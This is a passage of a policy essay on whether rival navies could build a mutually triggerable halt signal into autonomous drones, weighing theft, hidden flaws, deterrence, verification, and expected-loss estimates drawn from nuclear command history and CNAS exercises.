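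American forces have long accepted halts from their own side. According to Blair, every nuclear unit and strategic command post kept codes for an order to end a nuclear war, stored in the same safe as the launch codes. The order would have set a time when strikes had to stop, much like the fixed stopping time proposed for the strait. Missile crews can also block each other. If only one crew votes to launch, the 50 missiles in its squadron wait for at least 30 minutes, during which any other surviving crew can veto the launch.

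A halt that Red could trigger would give an enemy a power that the Air Force would not risk giving its own president. It would also have to work during a fight, when Frankel would have been ready to switch the destruct codes off. But Frankel noticed that each superpower would gain if the other installed destruct codes. Similarly, Red and Blue would each like the other's craft to have receivers but would rather not put them on their own, so neither is likely to install them unless the other agrees to do the same.

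### Theft and hidden flaws

A thief with one of Frankel's codes could destroy one missile, whereas in a direct halt a thief with Red's key could stop all 200 of Blue's craft. A relayed halt avoids this but is slower, and Blue would still have its own recall codes, which a spy could steal as Cooke did.

The US Navy made a similar trade in the 1990s. Blair reports that Pentagon investigators found that hackers could take over the main radio site for sending launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. The Air Force's Minuteman missile crews did not get the same instruction, because a surprise attack might destroy their missiles while they checked the order. Blue's drones are more like the Minuteman missiles, since a two-minute check would end after all 400 craft had joined the fight.

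Having an officer relay the halt would also fit American policy on nuclear weapons, which requires a human in the loop for decisions "to initiate and terminate" their use. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* reports that Britain and France adopted versions of the same commitment. The commitment does not cover conventional drones, so it would not forbid an automatic halt in the strait. But it suggests that these governments want people to decide when to stop as well as when to start, at least with their most dangerous weapons.

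A hidden flaw is harder to deal with than a stolen code because nobody knows that it needs replacing. It could sit in Blue's receivers for years until Red used it in the first minute of a war. A joint halt would help against outsiders. If Blue and Red each designed one of the two signature checks, and each check had a 1% chance of containing a flaw that a third state knew about, that state would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to break both, assuming the flaws are independent. A joint halt would help much less against Red, which holds one of the two keys and needs to break only Blue's check, so the risk is still 1%. A flaw in the software that reads the incoming message could bypass both checks. To get this partial protection, Blue would have to accept that Red could prevent any halt by refusing to sign.

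### When one side relies more on machines

A halt that applied only to autonomous craft would weaken the two navies unequally if one relied on them more. Suppose Blue and Red each have 200 autonomous craft near the strait, but Blue has two crewed destroyers there and Red has eight. If each destroyer is worth 20 craft in a fight (a crude, invented figure), Red's force is worth 360 craft and Blue's 240, a ratio of 1.5 to one. Once the craft are halted, the ratio is four to one. CNAS lists unequal capabilities and unequal effects among the usual obstacles to agreements of this kind.

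Shortening the pause would not solve this. A subsonic missile crosses 30 kilometres in 100 seconds, so Red's destroyers could do great damage even in a two-minute halt. A joint halt could cover the destroyers too, but their captains would have to receive and follow an order, which takes longer than switching off a drone. Red would also give up its advantage and would want something in return. The balance would change every time either navy bought more drones, so the two governments would have to keep renegotiating the terms.

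### Weaker deterrence

Blue's craft protect its ships partly because Red expects them to fight back. If Red believed it could halt them, even for a minute, it would be more tempted to attack. Blue could follow Frankel and disable the halt once war had begun. This would restore the deterrent for the rest of the war but not for the opening attack, because Red could send the halt signal with its first missiles, before Blue knew the war had begun.

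Keeping some forces outside the halt would help more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are confident in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. Similarly, Blue could accept a halt more easily if it had crewed submarines, or aircraft ashore, that would survive Red misusing the halt. But leaving out more weapons would reduce how much of the fighting the halt can stop.

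Some governments may not want to remove the danger of an accident. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart 2024) says that Chinese officials appear to be deliberately raising the perception of risk to discourage American military operations near China. If that is correct, a halt that made encounters safer would reduce China's influence over where American ships go. Restricting the halt to peacetime would not meet this objection, because peacetime is when the perceived risk keeps ships away.

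A halt could also make commanders bolder. Frankel mentions the worry that a president who could abort missiles in flight might launch them as a threat and "play chicken", though he thought the history of nuclear weapons made this unlikely. Such a gamble is easier to imagine with drones, which are cheap and carry no crew. If Blue's officers were sure they could stop any fight within a minute, they might send their boats closer to Red's.

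### Using the pause to regroup

In a 30-minute halt, a surface boat with a top speed of 40 knots could travel 37 kilometres, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour could travel 90. Either side could use the time to surround the other's ships or bring up reserves. A five-minute halt would limit the boat to about six kilometres and the drone to 15, but it might end before the two governments could reach each other by telephone. The governments could instead order every craft to stay where it was, which would work for boats but not for loitering munitions with an hour's battery.

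How much this objection matters depends on when the halt comes. After a day of fighting, one side is usually winning and would be worse off if a halt let the other recover. Twenty seconds into the fight in the strait, only eight craft are involved and neither side has an advantage to protect. Blue and Red could therefore agree that their weapons would accept a halt only in the first ten minutes after the first shot. They could not then use the signal to end a longer war and would have to rely on ordinary orders, as Germany did in 1945.

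### Comparing the expected losses

Blue's decision can be put as a comparison. The halt is worth having if

p × L > r × C

A state gains from building in a halt if the average yearly loss it prevents from accidental fights is greater than the average extra loss from somebody exploiting it. Suppose an accidental fight has a 2% chance of happening each year and the halt would save one state, Blue, $1 billion, an average of $20 million a year. Suppose also that exploitation has a 0.5% chance each year and would cost Blue an extra $8 billion in ships, an average of $40 million a year. Blue should then refuse the halt unless it can reduce the chance of exploitation to below 0.25%.

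A wartime disable switch makes the halt harder to exploit but also less useful for stopping accidental fights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Blue uses the switch only on strong evidence that war has begun, and the halt is then off in 75% of attempts at exploitation and 20% of accidental fights. If Blue instead uses it at the first sign of a crisis, the figures rise to 95% and 85%.

| Blue's policy | Loss avoided per year | Loss from exploitation per year | Net benefit |
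|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | $20 million | $40 million | −$20 million |
| Switch off on strong evidence of war | $16 million | $10 million | +$6 million |
| Switch off at the first sign of a crisis | $3 million | $2 million | +$1 million |

The switch makes the halt worthwhile, but only by a small margin, and a nervous government that uses the switch early gets almost no benefit. Red would also have a switch. If Red's halt were off in 20% of accidental fights, independently of Blue's, both halts would be working in only 64% of them. In the middle row, that would cut the loss avoided to $12.8 million and the net benefit to $2.8 million.

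Frankel's switch was simpler because it affected only the owner's missiles and codes. If Blue announces that it is switching off the halt, Red may take this as preparation for an attack. If Blue says nothing, Red's craft will still obey a halt that Blue's craft ignore, which is what Red feared. The two sides could require ten minutes' notice, but then Blue's craft would stay open to exploitation for ten minutes after Blue had begun to expect war.

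These figures also leave out a much larger war. If one accidental fight in 20 led to a war that cost Blue $400 billion, a halt that prevented this would be worth another $400 million a year, far more than anything in the table. But if the halt tempted Red into one extra war of that size every thousand years, the expected cost would also be $400 million a year. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so two competent naval staffs could use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

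### The CNAS exercise

CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tried out confidence-building measures for uncrewed craft in a tabletop exercise. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Shugart drafted the measures and designed the game with Jacquelyn Schneider of Hoover. The options ranged from an American statement of new norms to extensive negotiations with China.

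The scenario was set in the South China Sea in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, and the United States had sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and small submarines in the area, and war seemed close. According to Founders Pledge, the workshop's participants included senior military officers and current and former American policymakers. They split into groups and considered how the crisis would unfold depending on which measures the two countries had adopted beforehand.

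The exercise supported Shugart's warning that such measures may fail in a full-blown crisis, because either side might set them aside to use its uncrewed craft. A government can show its resolve without killing anyone by sending a drone or shooting one down. CNAS calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. In March 2023, for example, the United States lost a drone over the Black Sea after a Russian fighter struck it, but the two countries did not go to war.

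This finding complicates the case for a halt. If governments see fights between drones as a safe way to release tension, they may not want to stop them automatically. The case is much stronger if the fighting is likely to spread to crewed ships, as it easily could in a crowded strait. CNAS expects that the pressure of large-scale combat would lead states to abandon any limits they had placed on their own lethal autonomy.

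The participants still concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China did not. Shugart told Breaking Defense that this would concede little, because the United States would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. Predictable steering and clear signals make encounters safer even when only one side uses them, but a navy that adopted a halt alone would give its opponent a way to stop its craft and get nothing in return.

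The exercise is weak evidence about a halt in particular. Shugart's proposals did not include one, and experts in a workshop can only guess what a government would do under attack. Agreements between India and China about their border provide some evidence from a real crisis. They limited military build-ups but did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020. CNAS suggests that the agreements may have kept the death toll down, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. Some Indian commentators say both sides have since violated the agreements regularly.

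### Chinese views on verification

China has some reason to want a halt, since its military doctrine stresses "effective control" in a crisis, which includes not starting a war by accident. Getting China to agree to compliance checks would be harder. CNAS, drawing on a study by the analyst Tong Zhao, reports that China tends to see verification as favoring the stronger party. Some Chinese experts believe the United States misused arms control inspections to open up Soviet society. China also tends to want trust before verification, while Western governments usually hope verification will build trust.

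China would therefore be unlikely to accept a halt that depended on each side inspecting the other's software, even if such inspections could prove anything. Regular drills might be more acceptable, because neither side would have to open its weapons to inspectors. On an agreed day, Red would send a test halt and watch Blue's craft stop, and then Blue would do the same to Red's. But the drills would show only that the receivers worked on that day, and each side would learn something about how quickly the other's craft react.

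China also prefers multilateral verification to bilateral arrangements. It might therefore favour a third-party halt with a multinational staff, although this would be one of the slowest kinds. Keeping a line open for a relayed or joint halt would be harder still, because Beijing seems to treat military communication links as a reward for good behaviour. If it stopped answering when relations were bad, it could not relay a halt when one was most likely to be needed.

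### Limits built into the weapons themselves

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how a state could limit its own weapons in a way that a rival would believe. Their main concern is that other countries might attack the United States to stop it from becoming too powerful through advanced AI. To reassure them, the United States would have to show that it could not, or would not, use its advantage to threaten their survival.

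One of the more speculative options is the "active shield", which Eric Drexler proposed in 1987. This is a weapon with a built-in constraint that lets it fire only in response to an attack. A rival would find it reassuring only if three conditions held. The rival must be sure that the constraint is real and that nobody can remove it. Weapons with the constraint must make up a large enough part of the arsenal. And neither side must be able to trick the weapon about whether an attack is happening. Each government would have a reason to argue for a test for attacks that it secretly knew how to fool.

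A halt receiver is simpler than an active shield because it only has to check whether a valid message has arrived, while the shield has to determine who attacked whom. Patell and Guest make a similar point about limits on where a weapon can operate, which only require it to determine its own location. But the first two conditions also apply to a halt. Red would have to believe that Blue's receivers worked, and that Blue was not building another 200 craft without them.

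Patell and Guest also argue that an enemy trying to deceive such systems can often fake the absence of a signal by jamming, while faking its presence may require forging an authenticated message, which is usually harder. By that reasoning, a halt message is harder to exploit than an expiring permission, which jamming alone can end.

The same paper discusses automatic penalties. In one example, a switch cuts the power to a country's most important military data centres if sensors detect that the country has launched a first strike. A milder precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a report of serious violations would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Blue and Red could penalise misuse of the halt automatically too, but a false alarm might then trigger the penalty against a navy that had done nothing wrong.

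Each state could also deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it attacked during a halt. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much as it gained by breaking that promise. If exploiting the halt were worth $8 billion to Red, its deposit would have to be worth at least that much and be held where Red's navy could not take it back. The two governments might also ask for too small a deposit, because a state's intentions can change. Even if the Red officials who sign the agreement are sincere, their successors in ten years may not be.

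Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and are not sure it should. They are more hopeful about partial measures. A rival that is unsure whether it faces a threat may need only some reassurance, and several weak measures together might provide enough. For Blue and Red, this could mean starting with a relayed halt that covers only peacetime accidents and lasts a few minutes.

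Governments may choose partial measures that change nothing. In the 1990s Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Blair considers the agreement little more than public relations, says it added "not a single second" to the time needed for a launch, and compares re-aiming the missiles to changing television channels. An agreement on a halt that either navy could secretly switch off in a second would be just as easy to sign, and Blue would have no more reason to rely on it.
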